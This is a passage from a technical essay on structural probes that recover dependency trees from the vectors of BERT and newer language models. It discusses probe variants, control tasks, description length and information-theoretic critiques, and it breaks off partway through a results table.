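Tree distance may also explain agreement, since the subject is closer to its verb in the tree than any attractor is. The essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates this with four sentences that place more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe's trees contained errors, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close. They also stayed close when the verb had the wrong number, so BERT was probably not just pairing a verb with a noun of the same number. Four examples cannot establish this in general, and BERT receives the verb as part of its input.

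### Which dimensions the probe uses

Later variants change one part of the structural probe at a time. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, made it easier to find out which directions in the vector space matter. Multiplying by any matrix B amounts to rotating the space, stretching or shrinking each axis, and rotating again. The final rotation cannot change a distance, so they left it out:

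d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖s ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here Vᵀ is the rotation, s holds one scaling factor per axis, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. This orthogonal probe can represent exactly the same distances as the original, but a scaling factor near zero now shows that an axis has almost no effect on the distance.

On the larger BERT, the orthogonal probe ranked tree distances about as well as the original (a correlation of 0.842 compared with 0.843). It used 189 of the 1,024 axes for distance and 137 for depth. When Limisiewicz and Mareček added a penalty for using more axes, 76 were enough for a distance correlation of 0.835. Depth needed even fewer. A single axis gave a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.858 for all 137, so BERT's vectors come close to having one direction for tree depth.

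They also trained probes for several structures with the same rotation so that they could compare the axes. One of these structures was the hierarchy of word meanings in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a dog is a kind of animal. The probes for dependency trees and for this hierarchy shared no axes. Dependency trees were less completely separated from word order, since a probe for linear distance also used 23 of the 126 axes used for tree distance in this experiment.

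### Non-linear and hyperbolic probes

There is no obvious reason why a network should store trees in a form that a linear map can read. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix B but replaced the squared distance with one that levels off:

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ÷ 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly it does so. With multilingual BERT, this raised UUAS in all six languages they tested, and in English from 58.0% to 62.8%. These scores are lower than those of 2019, but the experiments used a different model, its final layer, Universal Dependencies trees and at most 12,000 sentences per language.

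White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. They suggest that the new distance works well because its formula resembles BERT's attention, which also applies an exponential function to a comparison of two transformed vectors.

However, higher UUAS does not support the conclusion about non-linear encoding. The new distance increases whenever ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² does, so for any given B it ranks word pairs in the same order as the linear probe. The minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so both probes would recover the same tree. The improvement must therefore come from training, which finds a better B.

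White and colleagues mention a likely reason. The new squared distance can never exceed 2 and hardly changes for words that are already far apart, so training concentrates on close pairs, which determine UUAS. In English, the correlation with tree distance over all pairs fell slightly, from 0.738 to 0.721, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) changed the geometry more fundamentally, by replacing Euclidean space with hyperbolic space. The number of words a tree can hold grows exponentially with its depth. The volume of a ball also grows exponentially with its radius in hyperbolic space, but much more slowly in Euclidean space.

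Their probe maps word vectors into a Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. A point at Euclidean distance r from the centre is at hyperbolic distance 2 tanh⁻¹(r) from it. This is about 1.1 at r = 0.5, 2.9 at r = 0.9 and 5.3 at r = 0.99, so there is plenty of room near the edge for the lower levels of a tree. The probe is trained like the original, but with squared hyperbolic distances in place of squared Euclidean ones.

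With only 64 dimensions, it raised UUAS from 79.8% to 83.7% on layer 7 of the smaller BERT and from 81.7% to 85.9% on layer 16 of the larger one. The gains were larger for long sentences and for relations that tend to span many words. The ordinary probe's score is therefore a lower bound on how much of the tree can be recovered.

Chen and colleagues argue that their hyperbolic probe is not simply a better parser, because it did no better than the ordinary probe on ELMo's context-free vectors or the left-to-right chain. That check is incomplete because it omits the untrained recurrent layer, the strongest baseline from 2019. It's also unclear whether BERT's geometry is hyperbolic. Squared distances in ordinary space can represent any tree exactly with enough dimensions, and the hyperbolic probe's advantage was greatest with few dimensions.

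### Labels and directions from angles

A distance cannot distinguish a subject from an object. In "The dog chased the cat", both nouns are one edge from the verb. But if each edge has its own direction in the vector space, that direction might also identify the relation. The survey *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives this as one possible explanation for the structural probe's success.

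Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, tested the idea with the Polar Probe. It is still a single matrix B, but training now has two goals. Squared distances must match tree distances, as before, and the angles between edges must reflect their labels. For two edges with difference vectors s and s′, the additional loss is

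(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)², where t = 1 if the edges have the same label and 0 if not

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. After training, the researchers average the edges of each type into a prototype. They label a new edge with the type of the prototype whose cosine with it is largest in absolute value. If the edge points the same way as the prototype, they read the head and dependent in that order, and if it points the opposite way, they reverse them.

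The probe can satisfy both goals only approximately, because they conflict when taken literally. Suppose every edge in the running sentence had length 1 and both article edges pointed in exactly the same direction. The step from "keys" to "The" would then be the same as the step from "cabinet" to "the", so the two articles would be at squared distance 1, the same as "keys" and "cabinet", although the articles' tree distance is 3.

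Even so, the Polar Probe recovered as many edges as the structural probe. It performed best with about 128 dimensions. Diego-Simón and colleagues also measured the labelled attachment score, which counts an edge only if its direction and label are also correct. At layer 16, the score was 70.2% for the larger BERT, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. The last two are 2023 language models with about 7 billion parameters. On Llama-2-7B, the Polar Probe scored almost twice as high as a structural probe whose edges the researchers labelled in the same way.

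Even without a probe, the angles between edges separated pairs of edges with the same label from pairs with different labels fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that this is because words of the same class lie close together, so that edges from nouns to articles, for instance, resemble one another. The AUC was only 0.74 in the structural probe's space but 0.95 in the Polar Probe's. A Polar Probe trained on a language model with random weights scored 0.50, no better than chance.

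They also tested nested sentences such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". When they plotted the transformed vectors, the words of the main clause formed almost the same shape with or without the nested clauses. A general code for syntactic relations would produce this result, although all 100 test sentences followed one template.

### Newer language models

Larger and more recent models have not generally given higher scores. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained 64-dimensional structural probes on five models, using the same Penn Treebank sentences for each. They also tested a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with randomly shuffled words.

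| Model | Words that can influence a vector | Highest UUAS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT Base | Both sides | 81.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3 Base | Both sides | 78.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | Left only | 78.3 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | Left only | 77.6 |
| ModernBERT Base | Both sides | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences | Both sides | 9.3 |

GPT-J-6B has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 but scored less than one point higher. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe for each set of vectors, so a difference that small may be due to chance. The GPT models are at a disadvantage because they compute the vector for "keys" before they receive "rattle". But this cannot fully explain BERT's lead, because ModernBERT also uses words on both sides and scored lowest of the five.

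The model trained on shuffled sentences scored far below even the left-to-right chain, so information about which words tend to occur in the same sentence is evidently not enough for the probe to recover a tree.

The probes were best at recovering relations in fixed expressions such as "up to" and between passive verbs and their auxiliaries. They were worst at recovering links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". This is partly because accuracy falls with linear distance, as *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found.

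In many newer models, the tree is also easiest to recover at an earlier layer, relative to network size, than in BERT. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained structural probes on every layer of 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. UUAS typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half of the network. Vigneaux and colleagues found the peak in GPT-J-6B after layer 8 of 28, compared with layer 15 of 24 for the larger BERT in 2019.

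Some researchers now use UUAS to measure the effect of changes to a model. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a method for supplying parse trees to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The method increased UUAS mainly in the lower and upper layers, which may have had more room for improvement than the middle layers.

A probe's distances may also contain information that was not in its training target. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained 64-dimensional probes on 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then applied the probes to 1,000 sets of three questions, such as:

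- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In the parse that Chen and Chin intend, the pronoun before "eat" or "ate" is the subject of that verb in all three questions, so the tree distance between them is always 1. But compared with the "see" question, the probes placed the pronoun and verb farther apart in the "expect" question and closer together in the "think" question. This pattern appeared in all 13 models, at a majority of layers. The extra word "to" could explain the greater distance but not the smaller one, because the pronoun and verb are adjacent in both the "see" and "think" questions.

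Chen and Chin argue that the models represent a kind of clause boundary that Noam Chomsky's Minimalist theory includes and Universal Dependencies does not. The differences were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on distances of about 2 to 3, and may have a simpler explanation. As Chen and Chin note, another analysis of "expect him to eat" attaches "him" to "expect", which puts "him" two edges from "eat". If the treebank used to train the probes often treats both "expect him to eat" and "see him eat" this way, the pronoun and verb are closer in the "think" question, and the probes would have learned this from the trees. Chen and Chin checked the distances with an automatic parser, but that check does not rule out this explanation.

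## Whether the tree is in the vectors or learned by the probe

The usual training portion of the Penn Treebank gives a probe nearly 40,000 sentences with their correct trees, enough to train a parser from scratch. Even if a model's vectors recorded only each word's identity and position, a powerful probe could learn that articles attach to the next noun and recover several edges of "The keys to the cabinet rattle". Its accuracy would then reveal little about the language model.

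The structural probe's baseline on untrained vectors reduces the concern that the probe learns the tree itself, but it doesn't show how much of the score on trained vectors comes from the probe's training.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn labels that have nothing to do with language. In their control task for parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. In their control task for dependency edges, each word gets one of three rules at random, which attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If "the" drew the last of these rules, both articles in the running sentence would attach to "rattle". A probe can succeed only by memorizing the choice for each word. The measure is

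selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives results for ELMo's first recurrent layer. A bilinear probe scores a possible head j for word i as hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a learned matrix. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network, sets random inputs to zero during training.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
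| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Head of each word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of each word | Bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Head of each word | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The large hidden-layer probe was three points more accurate than the bilinear one at finding heads, but its lead was even larger on the arbitrary rules. Its gain in finding heads could therefore come from its greater capacity. Selectivity also depends heavily on how researchers train the probe, since dropout raised it from 6.6 to 16.7 on the same vectors.

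Critics doubt that control accuracy measures the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. This probe scored 74.48% on arbitrary part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests showed it to be the most selective probe in the comparison. One explanation is that if the vectors make a word's identity easy to read, they also make the control task easy.

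A more serious limitation for syntax is that the control task detects only memorization of individual words. A probe that learned from the treebank to attach articles to the next noun would do well on real trees and badly on the control task's arbitrary rules, so it would look selective. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property.

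Combining the control task with an untrained network gives better evidence. With a bilinear probe, Hewitt and Liang found the correct head for 79.9% of words from an untrained recurrent layer and 89.7% from ELMo's first layer. On the control task's arbitrary rules, the untrained layer scored slightly higher, 84.2% to 83.0%. Training on text therefore made real heads easier to find without making arbitrary ones easier to memorize.

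### Description length

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure the effort needed to achieve it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort by treating a probe as a way to compress labels. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability ½ takes one bit and a label with probability ⅛ takes three.

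Bob also needs the probe. In the "online" version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next block | their vectors)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on everything up to block i. A probe that learns the pattern from few examples gives a short code. The "variational" version instead charges for the probe's parameters directly:

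code length = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | vector)]

Here α is a distribution over parameters that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far β is from α. E averages over parameters drawn from β. A probe that needs many precise parameters gives a long code.

Voita and Titov applied both versions to real and arbitrary part-of-speech labels, using a large probe with two hidden layers. The table gives the online code lengths in thousands of bits.

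| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, arbitrary (%) | Code length, real | Code length, arbitrary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the input layer, the probe predicted arbitrary tags more accurately than real ones, but the arbitrary tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Accuracy on this layer was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight of ten probe designs, but their code was longer in all ten. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. On the first recurrent layer, it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for real tags and 272 and 260 for arbitrary ones.

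Description length still needs a baseline, because a short code doesn't show by itself that a model learned syntax. For dependency labels, the online code took 175,000 bits with ELMo's input layer, 106,000 with random weights above that layer and 74,000 with trained weights. Random mixing of neighbouring words therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total saving, and training accounts for the rest.

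### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the question of whether the vectors or the probe know the grammar is badly posed. Their argument applies to any label T, such as a word's part of speech or its relation to its head:

1. The natural measure of how much a vector R encodes about T is their mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who has the vector.
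2. A model computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else. Processing cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
3. Different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors. An ideal observer could therefore work back from the vectors to the sentence, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).
4. The two quantities are therefore equal, and the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

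The argument doesn't depend on training, so it holds equally for a network with random weights, provided the network gives different sentences different vectors. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the vectors encoding the structure. It also implies that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can build, since every real probe underestimates the true information.

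Pimentel and colleagues then trained deep probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared them with probes on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For parts of speech, BERT gave the higher estimate in only five languages. For dependency labels, BERT's estimate was higher in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was 12% of the total uncertainty.

That figure understates BERT's contribution. English dependency labels have 4.48 bits of uncertainty, of which 1.00 bit remains with the fixed vectors and 0.45 with BERT, so BERT removes over half of the uncertainty that the fixed vectors leave. The six negative gains for parts of speech should be impossible in theory, because BERT's vectors also contain each word's identity. The probes evidently failed to extract information that was there.

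### Ease of extraction

The argument is valid and its third premise is hard to dispute, but its first premise is the weak point. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, and that a unique number for each sentence would have as much information about syntax as BERT's vectors. This is because mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computation could learn, even if that requires breaking the encryption. A representation is useful because some of the computation needed to extract the information has already been done.

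Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this alternative and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied one. They limit the observer to a chosen family V of functions, such as all linear classifiers:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T | R) is the lowest average of −log₂ q(T | R) that any function q in V can achieve. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. A model can therefore make a tree more usable without adding any information to the sentence.

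Conditional probing uses this idea to measure what a vector adds to a baseline. Researchers usually subtract a baseline's score from the score of the contextual vectors, but that can mislead. Suppose a vector recorded only whether an ambiguous word such as "rattle" was a noun or a verb, and recorded nothing about unambiguous words. It would score worse than a fixed vector despite containing something the fixed vector lacks. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the probe both vectors, joined end to end:

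conditional score = score([B; R]) − score([B; 0])

where B is the baseline vector and 0 is a vector of zeros. On ELMo, with the input layer as B, the first recurrent layer added 1.00 bit about dependency labels and the second added 0.87. Ordinary subtraction gave 0.99 and 0.81. For coarse parts of speech, conditioning halved the gap between the two layers, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Some of the second layer's apparent weakness was therefore a loss of word identity, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. Conditioning on the input layer doesn't remove the help that random mixing gives, though B could equally be a vector from an untrained network.

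Any such measure depends on V, and researchers disagree about how to choose it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting accuracy over a range of probe complexities. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, let the model decide, by giving the probe the exact form of one of its attention heads. If wᵢⱼ is the attention weight between words i and j, the probe's probability for a tree is

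q(tree) = Π wᵢⱼ over the tree's edges ÷ the sum of the same product over all possible trees

On multilingual BERT, this probe extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the average English tree, or 90%. It extracted 25.5 bits from RoBERTa and did much worse on an untrained transformer. A symmetric version, closer to the structural probe, extracted only 23 bits. The tree is "easy to extract" in the concrete sense that a single attention head could recover most of it. The probe's result is an upper limit on what BERT's heads actually extract, and none of them produced weights that closely resembled trees.

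Restricting V to linear functions does not guarantee that a network has learned the property a probe recovers. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) simulated networks whose input depended on two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from a network with random weights and about 100 units. The two numbers explained only about 20% of the variation in that network's vectors, compared with 99% in the best trained version. Trees are much harder to read from random networks than two continuous numbers are, but we know this only from the untrained baselines.

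### A probe or a parser?

Even with the vectors and the form of the probe fixed, the score depends on what the probe is trained to do. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the structural probe's matrix B but trained it with a standard method for parsers, the structured perceptron. Its loss is

Σ d(i, j) over the edges of the correct tree − Σ d(i, j) over the edges of the minimum spanning tree

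where d is the distance computed with B. The invented distances used earlier for "The keys to the cabinet rattle" show the difference. The correct tree has a total length of 5.8, and the minimum spanning tree, which wrongly links "cabinet" to "rattle", has a total of 5.6. The parser's loss is therefore 0.2. It falls to zero as soon as "cabinet" is closer to "keys" than to "rattle", even if every distance is still far from the true number of edges. The structural probe would go on adjusting all fifteen.

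Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the structural probe and the parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher correlation between predicted and true distances in all nine. That difference almost disappeared when they measured distances along each predicted tree instead of taking them directly from B, which put the parser ahead by an average of 0.0006.

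Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, because it is well established and nobody had justified preferring the correlation. That is sensible if the question is whether the edges can be recovered. But Hewitt and Manning's claim was about the geometry of the whole space, which a parser that only sorts pairs into near and far doesn't test. A reviewer objected that the parser's loss assumes the answer is a tree. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe is trained on the same trees, converted into distances. Two matrices of the same size can score 11 points apart on the same vectors, so neither score can be a measure of how much syntax is in BERT.

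### Trees without a trained probe

The most direct way to stop a probe from learning grammar is not to train one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, recovered trees from BERT by measuring how much each word affects the model's representation of every other:

1. Mask word i and record BERT's vector at that position.
2. Mask word j as well and record the vector at position i again.
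3. Take the distance between the two vectors as the impact of j on i.
4. Repeat for every pair, and find the tree with the greatest total impact among those whose edges do not cross.

If BERT relies on the subject to represent a masked "rattle" in the running sentence, masking "keys" should change the vector at "rattle" more than masking "cabinet" does. Wu and colleagues supplied the correct root for both BERT and the baselines. The table gives the percentage of words attached to the correct head.

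| Method | Penn Treebank sentences of up to 10 words | Universal Dependencies sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, perturbed masking | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Always choose the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |

BERT's advantage over random weights is large and cannot come from labelled trees, because the method has no parameters to fit to them. Its advantage over always choosing the next word is modest, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the dependencies BERT has learned are mostly simple and local. When they measured the change in the masked word's probability instead of the change in its vector, BERT did slightly worse than the next-word rule on the Universal Dependencies sentences.

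Part of the shortfall comes from differing conventions. In "It closed on Sunday", the method made "on" the head of "on Sunday", as many grammars do, while the head in the treebank is "Sunday". With edge direction ignored, BERT recovered 52.1% of edges in the Universal Dependencies sentences, compared with 39.9% for the next-word rule.

These scores are far below the structural probe's roughly 80%, although the test sentences differ. Some of the gap may come from grammar that the structural probe learned from its training trees. But one word can also affect another through meaning or a familiar phrase. The structural probe uses the matrix B to filter out such effects, and perturbed masking has no way to do so. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence that the tree is absent. Wang and Utiyama (2024), in *On Eliciting Syntax from Language Models via Hashing*, later adapted a pretrained model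 to produce trees from raw text, without labelled examples, and report competitive results.

### What a controlled probe result licenses

Researchers still use control tasks on newer models, but now tailor them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a vector from a model's written reasoning into another attempt will lead the model to the right answer. Earlier vectors succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

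For dependency trees, the obvious shortcuts for a probe are word identity, word order and the influence of neighbouring words. An untrained network's vectors contain all of these, so they are a more relevant control than arbitrary labels. Agarwal and colleagues also check whether the vectors are just better in general, by training a probe to predict how similar two words' GloVe vectors are when both words have the same part of speech.

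*Excess Separability* (2026) gives the general rule that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. Under that rule, the results on ELMo and BERT support the claim that training on raw text made dependency edges much easier for a simple function to extract than they were from the words and an untrained network. The results don't establish what percentage of the tree the model "knows", because that number changes with the probe, its training and the metric. They also don't show that the model uses the tree.

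## Whether probes find syntax or word meaning and word position

Training on raw text makes dependency edges easier to extract, but a probe may still be relying on something other than syntax. Words that depend on each other also tend to be related in meaning and to stand close together. In "The dog barks", a probe with no information about subjects and verbs could link "dog" to "barks" because dogs bark, or because the two words are adjacent. Researchers have therefore tested probes on sentences in which meaning and distance no longer indicate which words depend on each other.

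### Replacing content words with invented ones

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removes meaning from test sentences in an English Universal Dependencies treebank but keeps their syntactic trees. It replaces many of the content words with invented words that have the same inflection. For example, "I enjoyed your presentations very much" became "I povicated your briticists very much". An English speaker can still tell from the function words and endings that "povicated" is a verb and "briticists" is its object.

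They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, the structural probe and a variant of it trained like a parser, and tested them on both versions. A probe that relied on syntax alone should do equally well on both.

Neither probe maintained its accuracy. The parser-style probe lost an average of 15.4 points of UUAS across the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. All three models still beat every baseline, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than the baseline that combined fixed word vectors with position vectors. That difference must come from information about the surrounding words, because the baseline already contains each word's identity and position.

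For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. Their simplest strong baseline ignores the words and always predicts a typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, although its correlation fell by only 0.041. RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a left-to-right chain. BERT's small original lead is more worrying than the drop, since a guess based on sentence length alone came within 0.078 of BERT on ordinary text. Trees without directions or labels are fairly easy to guess, since a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees, compared with over a billion once each edge has a direction and a label.

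Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the fault may lie in the probes, which were trained only on ordinary sentences. A fairer test would also train the probes on invented words, but too few were available.

Invented words are also unfamiliar to the language model, which could change its vectors in ways unrelated to syntax. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly different models represent the same input. Similarity was highest for natural sentences. It was 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for grammatical sentences with invented content words, and 0.31 for lists of invented words, so keeping the sentence structure did little to preserve similarity once the words were invented. A probe fitted to ordinary vectors could easily fail on sentences with invented words even if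 the model had identified their structure.

A perfect score on this test may also be impossible. In "She ate pasta with a fork", the last phrase belongs with "ate", and in "She ate pasta with cheese" it belongs with "pasta". With invented nouns, no reader could tell which was meant, but the probes are still scored against the tree of the original sentence. So the drop shows that the probes do better with familiar, meaningful words, but its size is a poor measure of how much of their earlier success came from something other than syntax.

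Newer models keep some sensitivity to structure when the words are invented. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models did better on grammars with hierarchical rules than on grammars whose rules depend on word positions. When the researchers replaced every word with an invented one, this advantage shrank but remained in all the models. This evidence comes from the models' behaviour, so it avoids the problem of a probe trained on the wrong kind of sentence.

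### Distance, depth and nearby nouns

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* keeps real words and varies the structure around them. The researchers trained structural and Polar Probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and the larger BERT. They then tested them on treebank sentences and on 80,000 generated sentences, including ones built like these:

- The dog slowly and calmly walks.
- The dog near the horse behind the cow walks.
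- The dog that the horse that the cow follows sees walks.
- The dog thinks that the horse hopes that the cow walks.

Adverbs between the subject and verb add distance without adding another noun. Even so, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

The probes also recovered the link between the innermost subject and verb of a nested sentence ("the cow follows") less often when it was more deeply nested, even though the two are always adjacent. For these adjacent words, the probes did no better than distances between the model's raw vectors. Within a nested sentence, though, the probes recovered the inner links better than the outer ones, which are shallower but longer, so the distance between words evidently had more influence than depth.

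The researchers measured how predictable the head and the dependent were, using surprisal, and found only small and inconsistent effects on accuracy. If the probes mostly recognized familiar word combinations, they should have done worse on surprising words. The finding also makes it more likely that invented words cause trouble partly because they are unfamiliar, not only because they make the sentence meaningless.

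The most damaging result concerns sentences like "The keys to the cabinet rattle". With just one phrase such as "to the cabinet" between subject and verb, the Polar Probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones. It tended to link the verb to both nouns. A tree that links "rattle" to both "keys" and "cabinet" cannot also include the correct edge between the two nouns, because that edge would close a loop. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT, which also uses the words to the right.

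Unexpectedly, the probe made more of these errors when both nouns had the same number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when they differed, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". In agreement tests, a noun of a different number makes the verb harder to choose, but here it makes the subject easier to find because only one noun matches the verb. The probe also made more errors when the verb did not agree with its subject. The recovered trees therefore depend partly on agreement and not just on which words are close together.

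The researchers suggest several causes for the bias towards nearby words. Most edges in the training treebank join neighbouring words, so a probe learns to favour them. The model may also store the tree in a form that a linear probe distorts, or may not represent it accurately. The probes still recovered far more edges than a baseline based on linear distance, and more than the raw vectors did, so proximity cannot fully explain their success.

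### Which relations are easy to recover

Overall accuracy combines results on easy and hard relations. Vigneaux and colleagues scored 42 dependency relations separately in their five models and looked for properties that predict a relation's score. Frequency predicted it poorly. Links from a verb to an adverbial clause, such as one beginning with "because", are nearly as common in the treebank as links from passive verbs to their auxiliaries, but far harder to recover.

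A better predictor was the variety of words that serve as heads in a relation. Vigneaux and colleagues measured it as

diversity = −Σ p(x) log₂ [Σ Z(x, y) p(y)]

where p(x) is the share of the relation's edges with head x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two heads' fixed word vectors, from 0 to 1. The outer sum runs over heads x and the inner one over heads y. If a relation had two equally common heads, its diversity would be 1 bit if they were unrelated, 0.42 bits if their similarity was 0.5, and 0 if their vectors were identical. Many different but similar heads therefore add little diversity.

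For BERT, the best-fitting formula was

accuracy ≈ 1.045 − 0.252 × mean log distance + 0.163 × spread of log distance − 0.082 × head diversity

Doubling all of a relation's distances lowers its predicted accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and each extra bit of head diversity lowers it by about 8. A wider spread of distances raises predicted accuracy because, at a given average distance, it tends to mean more short links. The same three properties explained 61% to 75% of the variation across relations in the five models. Diversity among dependents had no comparable effect.

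Vigneaux and colleagues see this as a limit on abstraction, since a fully abstract representation of "subject" should not depend on which verbs take subjects. This is reasonable, but long links and varied heads could make a relation harder for any parser. Distance also doesn't affect every relation. In BERT, accuracy on complement clauses, as in "I think he needs cookies", stayed almost constant over a wide range of distances, which would not happen if the probe mainly joined nearby words.

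To check that the pattern comes from what the models learned, Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on the RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences. The distance coefficient fell from −0.252 to −0.002, and the three properties explained only 20% of the variation. Fixed expressions such as "up to" went from being one of the easiest relations to one of the hardest.

This control is less informative than it seems, because the shuffled model's UUAS was only 9.3%. A random tree for a sentence of n words contains on average a fraction 2/n of the correct edges, which is 9% for 22 words. The probe therefore performed at about chance, which leaves almost no pattern to find in its results. Other researchers have extracted much more from the same model.

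### Models trained on shuffled sentences

The model comes from Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They asked whether masked models succeed because they learn grammar or because they learn which words tend to occur together. They trained RoBERTa on sentences with every word moved to a new position. Other versions kept some short sequences intact. They trained another model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removed even the information about which words share a sentence.

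They then trained probes to find each word's head in normal Penn Treebank sentences. They also ran tests on agreement and other minimal pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Training text | Heads, neural probe | Heads, linear probe | Agreement in Linzen's Wikipedia sentences | Marvin and Linzen's minimal pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal sentences | 87.0 | 66.5 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
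| Shuffled, some four-word sequences kept | 85.6 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
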